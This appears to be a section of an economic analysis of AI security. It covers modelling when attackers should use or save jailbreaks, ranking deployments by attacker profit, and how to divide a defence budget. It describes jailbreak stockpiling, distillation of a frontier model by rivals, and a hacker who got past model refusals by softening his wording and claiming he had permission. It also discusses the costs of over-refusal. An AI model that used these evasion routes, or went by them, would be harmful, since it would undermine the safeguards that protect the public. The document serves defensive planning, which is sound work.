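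When a system is low-profile, the lack of a reported attack is weak evidence that none has happened. Suppose a defender believes there is a 20% chance that a public chatbot has suffered a custom attack, and that its provider would detect and publish 30% of such attacks. If no report appears, the chance falls to about 15%. For an internal assistant with the same 20% starting chance, where perhaps 2% of attacks would become public, it would fall only to 19.7%. The defender shouldn't lower the assistant's rank just because no attack on it has been reported.

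### Saving a jailbreak for a better model

Custom jailbreaks may also be rare in these reports because attackers are saving them. The blog post *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* models the decision to use a jailbreak now or save it. Using it risks exposing it, while waiting gives the attacker a chance to use it on a more capable model.

Let *h* be the jailbreak's half-life in months, *t* the number of months in which model capability doubles and *D* the number of months the attacker waits. If using the jailbreak today is worth 1, then

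expected value = 2^(−*D*/*h*) × (1 + *D*/*t*)

The first part is the chance that the jailbreak still works. It halves every *h* months. The second part is the value of a working jailbreak, which grows by 1 each time capability doubles. The expected value peaks where its rate of change is zero, which happens when 1 + *D*/*t* = *h* / (*t* × ln 2). This gives

best wait = *h* / ln 2 − *t*

or no wait if the result is negative.

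*Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* takes its doubling time, roughly 4.3 months, from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete. If progress has since sped up a little, so that capability doubles every 3.6 months, the attacker should wait only when the half-life is longer than about two and a half months.

| Half-life | Best wait | Chance the jailbreak still works | Expected value, compared with 1 today |
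|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | None | 100% | 1.00 |
| 3 months | 0.7 months | 85% | 1.02 |
| 6 months | 5.1 months | 56% | 1.34 |
| 12 months | 13.7 months | 45% | 2.18 |

With a six-month half-life, waiting about five months raises the expected value by a third but leaves a 44% chance that the attacker ends up with nothing. A criminal who needs money soon might reasonably use the jailbreak at once.

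The result depends heavily on the assumption that value grows by the same amount with each doubling of capability. If value doubled along with capability, an attacker with a six-month half-life would gain by waiting indefinitely, while one with a two-month half-life should still act immediately. If value stopped growing at twice today's level, the attacker with a six-month half-life should wait only 3.6 months. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* acknowledges that value could grow faster or slower than in its model.

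The model also leaves out substitutes. If open-weight models stay six months behind and their value grows at the same steady rate, the closed model's lead is always worth 6 / 3.6, or about 1.7 units. The target value then doesn't grow, while the jailbreak becomes less likely to work every month, so the attacker has no reason to wait. Waiting could still make sense for someone who needs an ability that no current model has. If that ability is four months away and the half-life is six months, the jailbreak has a 63% chance of still working by then, so using it later has to be worth at least 1.6 times as much as using it today to justify waiting.

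Another assumption is that the attacker can use the jailbreak only once, but occasional use may be hard to detect. If a little use today earned half a unit and reduced the jailbreak's later chance of working by a tenth, the attacker with the six-month half-life could expect 0.5 + 0.9 × 1.34, or about 1.7, compared with 1.34 from holding it back completely.

Jailbreaks may also fail suddenly when a new model comes out, rather than at a steady rate. In 0DIN's collection, 91 jailbreaks worked on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. If all 11 were among the 91, only about 12% carried over. Saving a typical one for Fable 5 would then have been worthwhile only if it was more than eight times as valuable there as on Opus 4.8. But 0DIN already knew about these jailbreaks, and a secret one might last longer.

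There is no public evidence that attackers are stockpiling jailbreaks. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* says it is reasonably likely that some well-funded groups do, by analogy with software exploits, but documents no cases. The criminal who tried to reach an unreleased Claude model clearly valued a newer model, but that doesn't show they had a jailbreak ready for it.

The release of Fable 5 was a good opportunity to use a saved jailbreak. Apart from one distillation case, Anthropic found no misuse of Fable or Mythos models in the operations it disrupted up to August 2026. This is weak evidence against attackers stockpiling jailbreaks, since they may have escaped detection or may still be waiting. Better evidence, in favour of stockpiling, would be seized files showing that a group had tested and stored jailbreaks, or a burst of strong, previously unseen jailbreaks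 within days of a major release.

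## Ranking deployments and dividing the defence budget

A defender can rank AI systems by the attacker's average profit, *p* × *V* − *C*, from the most likely custom attack on each. Suppose the systems are a shop's chatbot built on an open-weight model, the strongest commercially available model, a coding agent that 5,000 firms use, and one bank's internal assistant.

The chatbot's most likely attacker is a hobbyist with a jailbreak. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that anyone who wants answers without refusals can download the underlying model and remove its safeguards. Often somebody has already done so. The security vendor ThreatDown counted 822 new guardrail-free models on Hugging Face in April 2026, up from 75 in July 2025. Using the shop's chatbot only saves the attacker the computing bill, so its target value is perhaps $20. AISI's testers got past weak safeguards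 in about ten minutes, which would cost $33 at $200 an hour.

For the strongest general-access model, the best-documented custom attack is distillation by a rival developer. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges with Claude would have cost about $9 million at list prices. Zhipu gave up on copying Fable 5's hacking abilities, so suppose a campaign has only an even chance of success. If success is worth $60 million to the rival, the expected return is $30 million. A criminal jailbreak looks less likely. Results from the Fable 5 bounty suggest that a universal cyber jailbreak would take more than $67,000 of labour, and two weeks of use might earn a criminal group only $15,000.

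Criminals would probably attack the coding agent by tampering with a new release. Suppose 1,000 of the 5,000 firms install the release before the supplier withdraws it, and the stolen keys bring in an average of $500 per firm. LiteLLM suffered separate attacks in March and October 2026. The October attack, which Jensen and Wang traced, took at least 11 days, or $17,600 of labour.

The bank's assistant would appeal most to an extortion gang. Surnow's *Who Pays?* lists ransoms of $4.4 million from Colonial Pipeline, $15 million from the casino company Caesars and $19 million from the law firm Weil, Gotshal & Manges. Suppose the gang expects $4.4 million from attacking the assistant, but could make $3.4 million after expenses by taking data from mailboxes and shared folders instead. The assistant's target value is the difference, $1 million.

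| Deployment | Likeliest custom attack | Target value | Attack cost | Chance of success | Average profit | Harm to others if it succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest general-access model | Distillation by a rival | $60 million | $9 million (partly measured) | 50% | $21 million | $10 million |
| Coding agent | Tampered release, by criminals | $500,000 | $17,600 (partly measured) | 20% | $82,400 | $50 million |
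| Bank's assistant | Data theft by an extortion gang | $1 million | $60,000 | 10% | $40,000 | $20 million |
| Open-weight chatbot | Jailbreak by a hobbyist | $20 | $33 (partly measured) | 90% | −$15 | Close to zero |

The partly measured costs combine an observed quantity (exchanges, days or minutes) with list prices or an assumed wage. Every other figure is illustrative, although the bank's target value is based on a real ransom.

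### Changing the estimates tenfold

The target values are the least certain inputs, but the cost estimates could also be far off for a different attacker. The next table shows the average profit after changing one input at a time.

| Deployment | Value ÷ 10 | Value × 10 | Cost ÷ 10 | Cost × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest general-access model | −$6 million | $291 million | $29.1 million | −$60 million |
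| Coding agent | −$7,600 | $982,400 | $98,240 | −$76,000 |
| Bank's assistant | −$50,000 | $940,000 | $94,000 | −$500,000 |
| Open-weight chatbot | −$31 | $147 | $15 | −$312 |

Dividing the chance of success by ten has the same effect as dividing the value by ten.

The strongest model ranks first whatever happens to the other three deployments, but it would lose that place if distillation were worth only $6 million or cost $90 million. The observed campaigns make both possibilities unlikely. At a 50% chance of success, a $9 million campaign breaks even only if success is worth at least $18 million, and rivals have repeatedly run such campaigns.

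The coding agent ranks above the bank's assistant, but the order reverses if the bank's data is worth ten times as much as estimated or the attack costs a tenth as much. A defender should treat the two as tied until better evidence arrives.

Attacking the chatbot is never worth more than $147, too little for any professional to set aside other work. This makes its low position the most certain one in the ranking. However, if AI ends the scarcity of attackers and every cost falls tenfold, all four attacks become profitable.

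### Attackers' profit and harm to others

Profit helps predict which systems attackers will work on, but it does not tell a defender how much a successful attack would hurt everyone else. For each system,

expected harm = chance that somebody attacks × chance of success × harm if the attack succeeds

Attackers' profit mainly affects the first term. A defensive measure is worth buying if it reduces expected harm by more than it costs, whether or not the attacker makes much money.

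The harm figures in the ranking assume that 1,000 firms each spend $50,000 replacing keys and investigating after the coding agent's bad release, and that 200,000 bank customers each lose $100 in money and time. The $10 million figure for distillation, the least certain of the three, allows for crimes committed with a copy that lacks the original's safeguards.

If somebody attacks each system once, the expected harm is $10 million for the coding agent, $5 million for the strongest model and $2 million for the bank's assistant. The coding agent moves to first place, although the rival developer stands to gain about 250 times as much as the criminals.

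The two rankings can differ much more when attackers don't want money. Timm and colleagues cite cases in which people used AI models to plan mass shootings and bombings. Suppose a biology jailbreak costs a terrorist $1,400 to develop, earns nothing, and has a one in 10,000 chance of contributing to an attack that does $100 billion of damage. The expected harm is $10 million. A fraud jailbreak that costs the same, earns $20,000 and takes $50,000 from victims would attract far more people. But even 100 fraudsters for every terrorist would do only $5 million of expected harm, half as much as the terrorist.

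A company protecting its own money can reasonably start with the profit ranking, but a developer or government responsible for the public should use it only to estimate how often attacks will happen.

### How much to spend

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, developed a widely used model of how much a company should spend on protecting one set of information. Extra spending of *z* brings an average net benefit of

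[*v* − *P*(*z*)] × *L* − *z*

where *v* is the chance that an attack succeeds against the existing defences, *P*(*z*) the chance after the extra spending, and *L* the loss from a breach multiplied by the chance that somebody attacks. The company should stop when another dollar of security would reduce its expected loss by only a dollar.

Suppose a breach of the bank's assistant would cost the bank $5 million, roughly the 2024 average that Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues (2025) cite in *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks*. If there is an 80% chance of an attack in a given year and a 10% chance that it succeeds, the expected loss is $400,000. Using one of Gordon and Loeb's two families of formulas, let

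*P*(*z*) = *v* / (1 + *z* / $100,000)

so that the first $100,000 halves the chance of success and later spending achieves less. The best amount is then $100,000, or 25% of the expected loss.

For both families, Gordon and Loeb proved that the best amount to spend never exceeds 1/*e*, or about 37%, of the expected loss. For the bank, that limit is about $147,000. In the second family, a very vulnerable system can be so expensive to protect that the company should spend nothing extra on it, so additional money may be better spent on a less vulnerable system.

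Gordon and Loeb derive the 37% limit by assuming that the company already has some security, so new measures have no fixed costs, and that it cares only about average losses. They exclude catastrophes and the protection of national assets. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (Ebel and Mitra, 2022) explains that later proofs extended the limit to every log-convex formula. Log-convex roughly means that each extra dollar removes the same percentage of the remaining risk as the dollar before it, or a smaller one.

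In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson constructed formulas that break this condition. In one family of formulas, enough spending almost eliminates the risk, and the best amount to spend can approach 50% of the expected loss. With slightly looser mathematical assumptions, it can approach 100%.

Removing one of an agent's permissions can work like Willemson's examples. If removing its power to pay new suppliers costs $300,000 in staff time and eliminates a $400,000 expected loss, the company should do it, even though the cost is 75% of the loss. The 37% limit is therefore a poor rule for some of the most useful agent protections.

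### When the attacker responds

Gordon and Loeb assume that the chance of an attack is fixed. That is reasonable for accidents and some mass attacks, but someone building a custom attack can give up, try more often or change methods when the defences change.

The extortion gang targeting the bank breaks even when its chance of success is 6%, since 6% of the $1 million it would gain equals the $60,000 cost of the attack. Under the bank's formula, spending about $67,000 on defence reduces the chance of success from 10% to 6%, and spending slightly more makes the attack unprofitable. If this gang is the only threat, the bank can therefore avoid the $400,000 expected loss for less than the $100,000 that is optimal under Gordon and Loeb's model.

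In other cases the fixed-probability model recommends spending far too little on defence. Ebel and Mitra let the attacker see the defences before choosing how many attempts to make. In one of their examples, scaled into dollars, a breach costs the defender $1 million and earns the attacker the same amount. Each attempt costs the attacker $100,000 and, with no defence, has a 75% chance of success. The first $100,000 of defence halves that chance, with diminishing returns after that.

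If the defender assumes a single attempt, the optimal spending in the original model is about $174,000. This reduces each attempt's chance of success to 27%, but the attacker responds by making nearly four attempts instead of about two. The defender's spending and expected loss total about $861,000. Spending $688,000 would reduce the chance of success to 9.5%, at which point the attacker stops trying. This is the better choice, even at four times the original model's figure, because a partial defence leaves the attack profitable.

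### Finding flaws and repairing them

Majumdar and Chavan (2026) apply a similar approach to AI systems in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*. In a Stackelberg model, one side moves first and the other responds. Here the defender first invests in finding flaws before attackers do and in ending successful attacks quickly. The attacker sees this investment and decides how much effort to put into looking for a flaw.

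Let *m* be the rate at which the defender finds flaws and *u* the rate at which it ends attacks. The attacker chooses search effort *a*, at a cost of *c* per unit. Each unit finds flaws at a rate *r*, and a working attack earns *w* per unit of time. The attacker's average profit is

(*w* / *u*) × [*r* × *a* / (*r* × *a* + *m*)] − *c* × *a*

The first part is what the attacker earns before the defender ends the attack. The part in square brackets is the chance that the attacker finds the flaw first. The attacker makes no attempt at all when

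*m* × *u* ≥ *w* × *r* / *c*

so faster response can make up for slower discovery, and the other way round.

In their numerical example, the defender's discovery and response rates both start at 1, *w* is 4, *r* is 1 and *c* is 0.6. The product of the two rates has to reach about 6.67 to deter the attacker. If response stays fixed, the defender has to raise discovery to 6.67, which costs 3.40 units. Raising discovery to about 3.65 and response to 1.83 costs 2.58 units, about 24% less.

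The best division changes when attacks are cheaper. With *c* at 0.125, the defender should put all its extra money into response and accept that attacks will continue. Its spending and expected loss then total 4.10 units, compared with 6.57 if it can improve only discovery. When *c* reaches 4, the existing defences already deter the attacker.

Majumdar and Chavan chose these numbers for illustration, so the 24% saving is not a forecast for any real company. The model also assumes that the attacker's gains stop when the defender ends the attack. That fits a jailbreak or a stolen API key fairly well, but a thief can keep using stolen model weights or customer data after the attack ends. Discovery and prevention deserve more of the budget for such losses.

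### When more defence raises the return on attacking

Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, argues that deploying more defence can make AI more useful to an attacker. An attacker can use AI to make an attack stronger, and also to study and evade the defences. The second use is worthless if there are no defences to evade, so its value grows as the defender adds them. Bono's formula for the chance of a breach is

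*q* × *h* / [*q* × *h* + (1 − *q*) × (1 + *d*)]

where *q* is the chance before either side uses AI, *h* is the strength that AI adds to the attack and *d* is the strength of the defence after the attacker's AI has worn it down.

Suppose *q* is 50%, and the attacker's AI makes the attack 1.5 times as strong and the defence half as strong. A successful attack is worth $100,000, and using AI costs the attacker $12,000.

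| Strength of the defence | Chance of a breach without the attacker's AI | Chance with it | What the AI adds for the attacker | Chance after the attacker decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 60% | $10,000 | 50% |
| 1 | 33% | 50% | $16,700 | 50% |
| 8 | 10% | 23% | $13,100 | 23% |
| 20 | 5% | 12% | $7,500 | 5% |

With no defence, the AI isn't worth its $12,000 cost to the attacker. The first unit of defence makes it worth buying, and the chance of a breach stays at 50%, so the defender gains nothing from that spending. A much stronger defence makes the AI unprofitable again.

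This is a warning against stopping at a weak defence, not against defence in general. Bono thinks adopting AI costs close to nothing today, so attackers will use it whatever the defence. In that case, the chance of a breach falls from 60% to 50%, 23% and 12% as the defence improves, so even the first unit helps.

### Displacement

A bank that deters the extortion gang saves $400,000, but the gang may move to another bank. Attackers can also move from one AI model to another. Zhipu turned to models with weaker safeguards after failing to copy Fable 5, and the service for life scientists sent blocked requests to more permissive models. FAR.AI argues in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that safety across the industry therefore depends heavily on the weakest frontier models that attackers can reach.

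Let *H* be the harm that a developer prevents on its own model and *x* the share that reappears elsewhere. Then

benefit to the public = *H* × (1 − *x*)

If better safeguards prevent $8 million of harm through one model but $6 million of it recurs through other models, the public gains $2 million. Safeguards that cost $3 million would then be worthwhile for a developer that had to pay for the $8 million of harm, but not for the public. A developer that pays for little of the harm may instead reject safeguards that would benefit the public.

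Displacement is rarely complete. Some attackers give up, and those who switch to a less capable model may find that it fails at the step they need help with. Attackers who badly want one target may stay and change methods. Bono expects states that attack valuable infrastructure to do this, perhaps by replacing a complex attack with a simpler one that is harder to detect.

Displacement also affects how society should divide its spending. Strengthening the best-protected model further may mainly protect its developer, because displaced attackers would switch to an equally capable model that anyone can jailbreak for a few hundred dollars. Fixing the second model takes away that option.

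### Shared standards, information sharing and regulation

FAR.AI published its Minimal Standard for Safeguards alongside its leaderboard. The standard lists attacks that a frontier model should withstand, all of which other developers' deployed defences already stop. Governments could require it when they buy AI services or use it to decide which models need more testing. An outside standard would also address a complaint in the Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* that developers measure safety privately, against standards they set themselves, and do not have to publish the results.

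A developer could pass such a test by blocking the listed attacks and still be vulnerable to a new one, so FAR.AI does not treat a pass as proof of security. A standard also can't control what happens after a developer publishes a model's weights, so displaced attackers could still switch to one of those models, though perhaps a less capable one.

Information sharing could help companies recognise an attacker who moves between them. In Bono's model, a defender has to protect *N* places with a fixed capacity to analyse warnings. The attacker's advantage is proportional to

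*N* / [1 + *g* × (*N* − 1)]

where *g* measures how far a warning from one place helps protect the others. With ten places, the advantage is 10 if warnings don't help elsewhere, about 1.8 if *g* is one half, and 1 if every warning is fully useful everywhere.

That result applies to one organisation's products, and Bono extends it to separate companies by informal argument. A company that shares a warning bears the full burden but gets only part of the benefit, so companies will probably share too little and spend too much on diverting attackers to other companies. Google Cloud says it shares best practices with the industry, but general advice is much easier to share than details of a live attack, which may reveal customers' data or how a detector works. Bono also notes that shared warnings can't prevent a break-in at a supplier, only its later use. Firms that run the coding agent would still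 depend on the supplier's own security.

Regulation could require companies to share information, meet a standard or pay for more of the harm. Surnow suggests that the US government clarify when software providers are liable for insecure products, as carmakers are for unsafe vehicles. She also argues that companies that took reasonable care shouldn't pay for flaws in someone else's software. Liability therefore seems most suitable when a supplier could easily have prevented the harm, for example by cancelling an exposed key.

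There is a good argument against requiring ever stricter refusals. Lawfare describes a hacker who used GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 in more than 1,000 sessions. GPT-5.2 flagged one policy violation and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, but the hacker got past every flag by using less aggressive wording and saying he had permission. A rule strict enough to stop him would also have stopped security staff who ask for the same help.

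Tight limits on access have a similar drawback. Surnow notes that only about 50 organisations could use Anthropic's Mythos for its first two months, and later about 200, most of them large companies. This left smaller firms without one of the best tools for finding flaws in their own systems.

A shared standard for defending against simple, well-known attacks has the strongest case of the three, because companies can meet it without new research and it removes the easiest commercial systems for attackers to switch to. Information sharing is more useful against campaigns that span several companies, such as distillation through thousands of accounts. Regulation is best kept for harms to people who have no say in a company's security budget.

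### Choosing what to buy

The ranking also helps a defender choose between kinds of protection, because each one changes a different part of the attacker's calculation.

| Protection | When to spend more on it | Main cost to legitimate users |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | The model can give valuable or dangerous help that substitutes can't | Refusals of harmless requests |
| Account checks | The attack needs many accounts or depends on anonymity | Lost customers and less privacy |
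| Weight security | The company holds closed weights that a rival or state would want | Slower research |
| Limits on agent permissions | The agent can move money, publish code or read secrets | More approvals and manual work |
| Data provenance (checking where data came from) | The system learns from or looks up open sources before making valuable decisions | Less data, and slower updates |
| Faster response | Harm grows for as long as the attacker has access | Interruptions when staff wrongly shut something down |

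The developer of the strongest model would get the most from combining measures against distillation. The distillation Anthropic reported in February involved about 24,000 accounts. If identity checks raised the price of a fraudulent account from $30 to $300, that many accounts would cost an extra $6.5 million, and the rival's average profit would fall from $21 million to about $14.5 million. Altering replies to suspected distillers, as US agencies suggest, might halve the value of the data, which alone would reduce the profit to $6 million. With both measures, the rival would lose about $500,000 on average.

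Identity checks also drive away customers. Surnow argues that Anthropic's checks, access limits and strict safeguards greatly reduce its customer base. If checks drive away 1% of a developer's two million customers, each worth $200 a year in profit, the developer loses $4 million a year. That cost would be excessive for a model with good free substitutes, but it could be reasonable for one that rivals are spending millions to copy.

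False alarms can be the largest expense of a safeguard. Suppose a filter screens a million requests a day, of which 100 are malicious. It blocks 90% of the malicious requests and 1% of the harmless ones, or 90 malicious requests and about 10,000 harmless ones. If each of these false alarms costs 50 cents in lost time and business, the developer pays about $56 for every malicious request it stops. That is worth paying to stop a request that could help shut down a hospital, but not one that would produce an offensive joke.

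Account checks can make the filter more precise. If they flag 20,000 suspicious requests, including 80 of the malicious ones, and the filter screens only those, it will block 72 malicious requests and about 200 harmless ones, at a cost of $1.40 for each malicious request. The developer misses 18 more attacks, so this is a better choice for fraud than for biological weapons.

Some false alarms also weaken defence. Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* warns that restrictions on commercial models can block malware analysis and delay the response to an attack, while attackers use models without such limits. A developer could let verified security staff do more of this defensive work, but would then have to protect their accounts from theft.

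The coding agent's supplier should focus on controlling releases. If a second approval that an attacker can't switch off reduces the chance of a successful attack from 20% to 3%, the criminals lose an average of $2,600. The bank should limit how many files its assistant can open in an hour, and give each employee access only to files they are already allowed to read. If these limits halve the target value, the gang loses an average of $10,000, and most staff would hardly notice the change.

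Protecting model weights from theft matters a great deal for the developer of the strongest model and not at all for the shop, whose model anyone can download. RAND's security levels can help the developer decide which attackers to prepare for. On these estimates, none of the four systems needs much extra spending on data provenance, but that would change if the bank's assistant started using information from public websites to make lending decisions.

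All four owners should keep some money for response, because attacks tend to come in bursts. Callegaro and colleagues model this by letting each attack raise the chance of another soon afterwards. In their simulations, adjusting spending as attacks arrived worked better than following a fixed plan. A company that commits its whole security budget in January may have nothing left when a stolen key leads to a week of break-ins.

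### A baseline for every system and extra for a few

The main objection to ranking is that it can lead a company to neglect low-effort attacks on low-value systems. An attacker who sends the same malware to everyone will target those systems too, however the company ranks them. Surnow expects small and foreign firms to suffer the heaviest losses from AI-powered attacks, because they can't afford the protection that large companies have.

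A company should divide its defence budget in two. The first part gives every system, whatever its rank, inexpensive baseline protection against mass attacks. This includes cancelling exposed keys, limiting permissions and spending, keeping logs, blocking well-known jailbreaks and waiting a few days before installing non-urgent updates. The company then uses the ranking to divide the rest among the few systems likely to attract custom attacks.

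Suppose a company has $1 million to protect 200 AI systems, and the baseline costs $2,000 per system, or $400,000 in total. Cheap attacks cost 197 of the systems an average of $5,000 each a year, and the baseline prevents 80% of that loss, saving $788,000 a year.

The other three systems also face custom attacks, and each has an expected loss of $900,000 after the baseline. The formula used for the bank gives $200,000 per system as the best extra spending, which cuts each expected loss to $300,000 and lowers the total by $1.8 million. If the company also moved the baseline money from the 197 ordinary systems to these three, it would prevent about $274,000 of further losses but give up the $788,000 that the baseline saves on the ordinary systems.

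A separate model also supports keeping extra protection for a few systems. In *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026), the best amount of AI-specific defence is zero until the combined effect of a system's capability and potential breach loss passes a threshold. Writing that combined effect as *k* and the scale of deployment as *n*, the best amount above the threshold of *k* = 1 is

*n* × (√*k* − 1)

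The best amount is *n* when *k* is 4 and 2*n* when *k* is 9. The zero below the threshold applies only to dedicated AI defences, so it isn't a reason to skip ordinary measures such as cancelling old keys.

A company should also recalculate when it changes what a system can do. If the shop lets its chatbot issue refunds of up to $5,000, the baseline alone is no longer enough to protect it.
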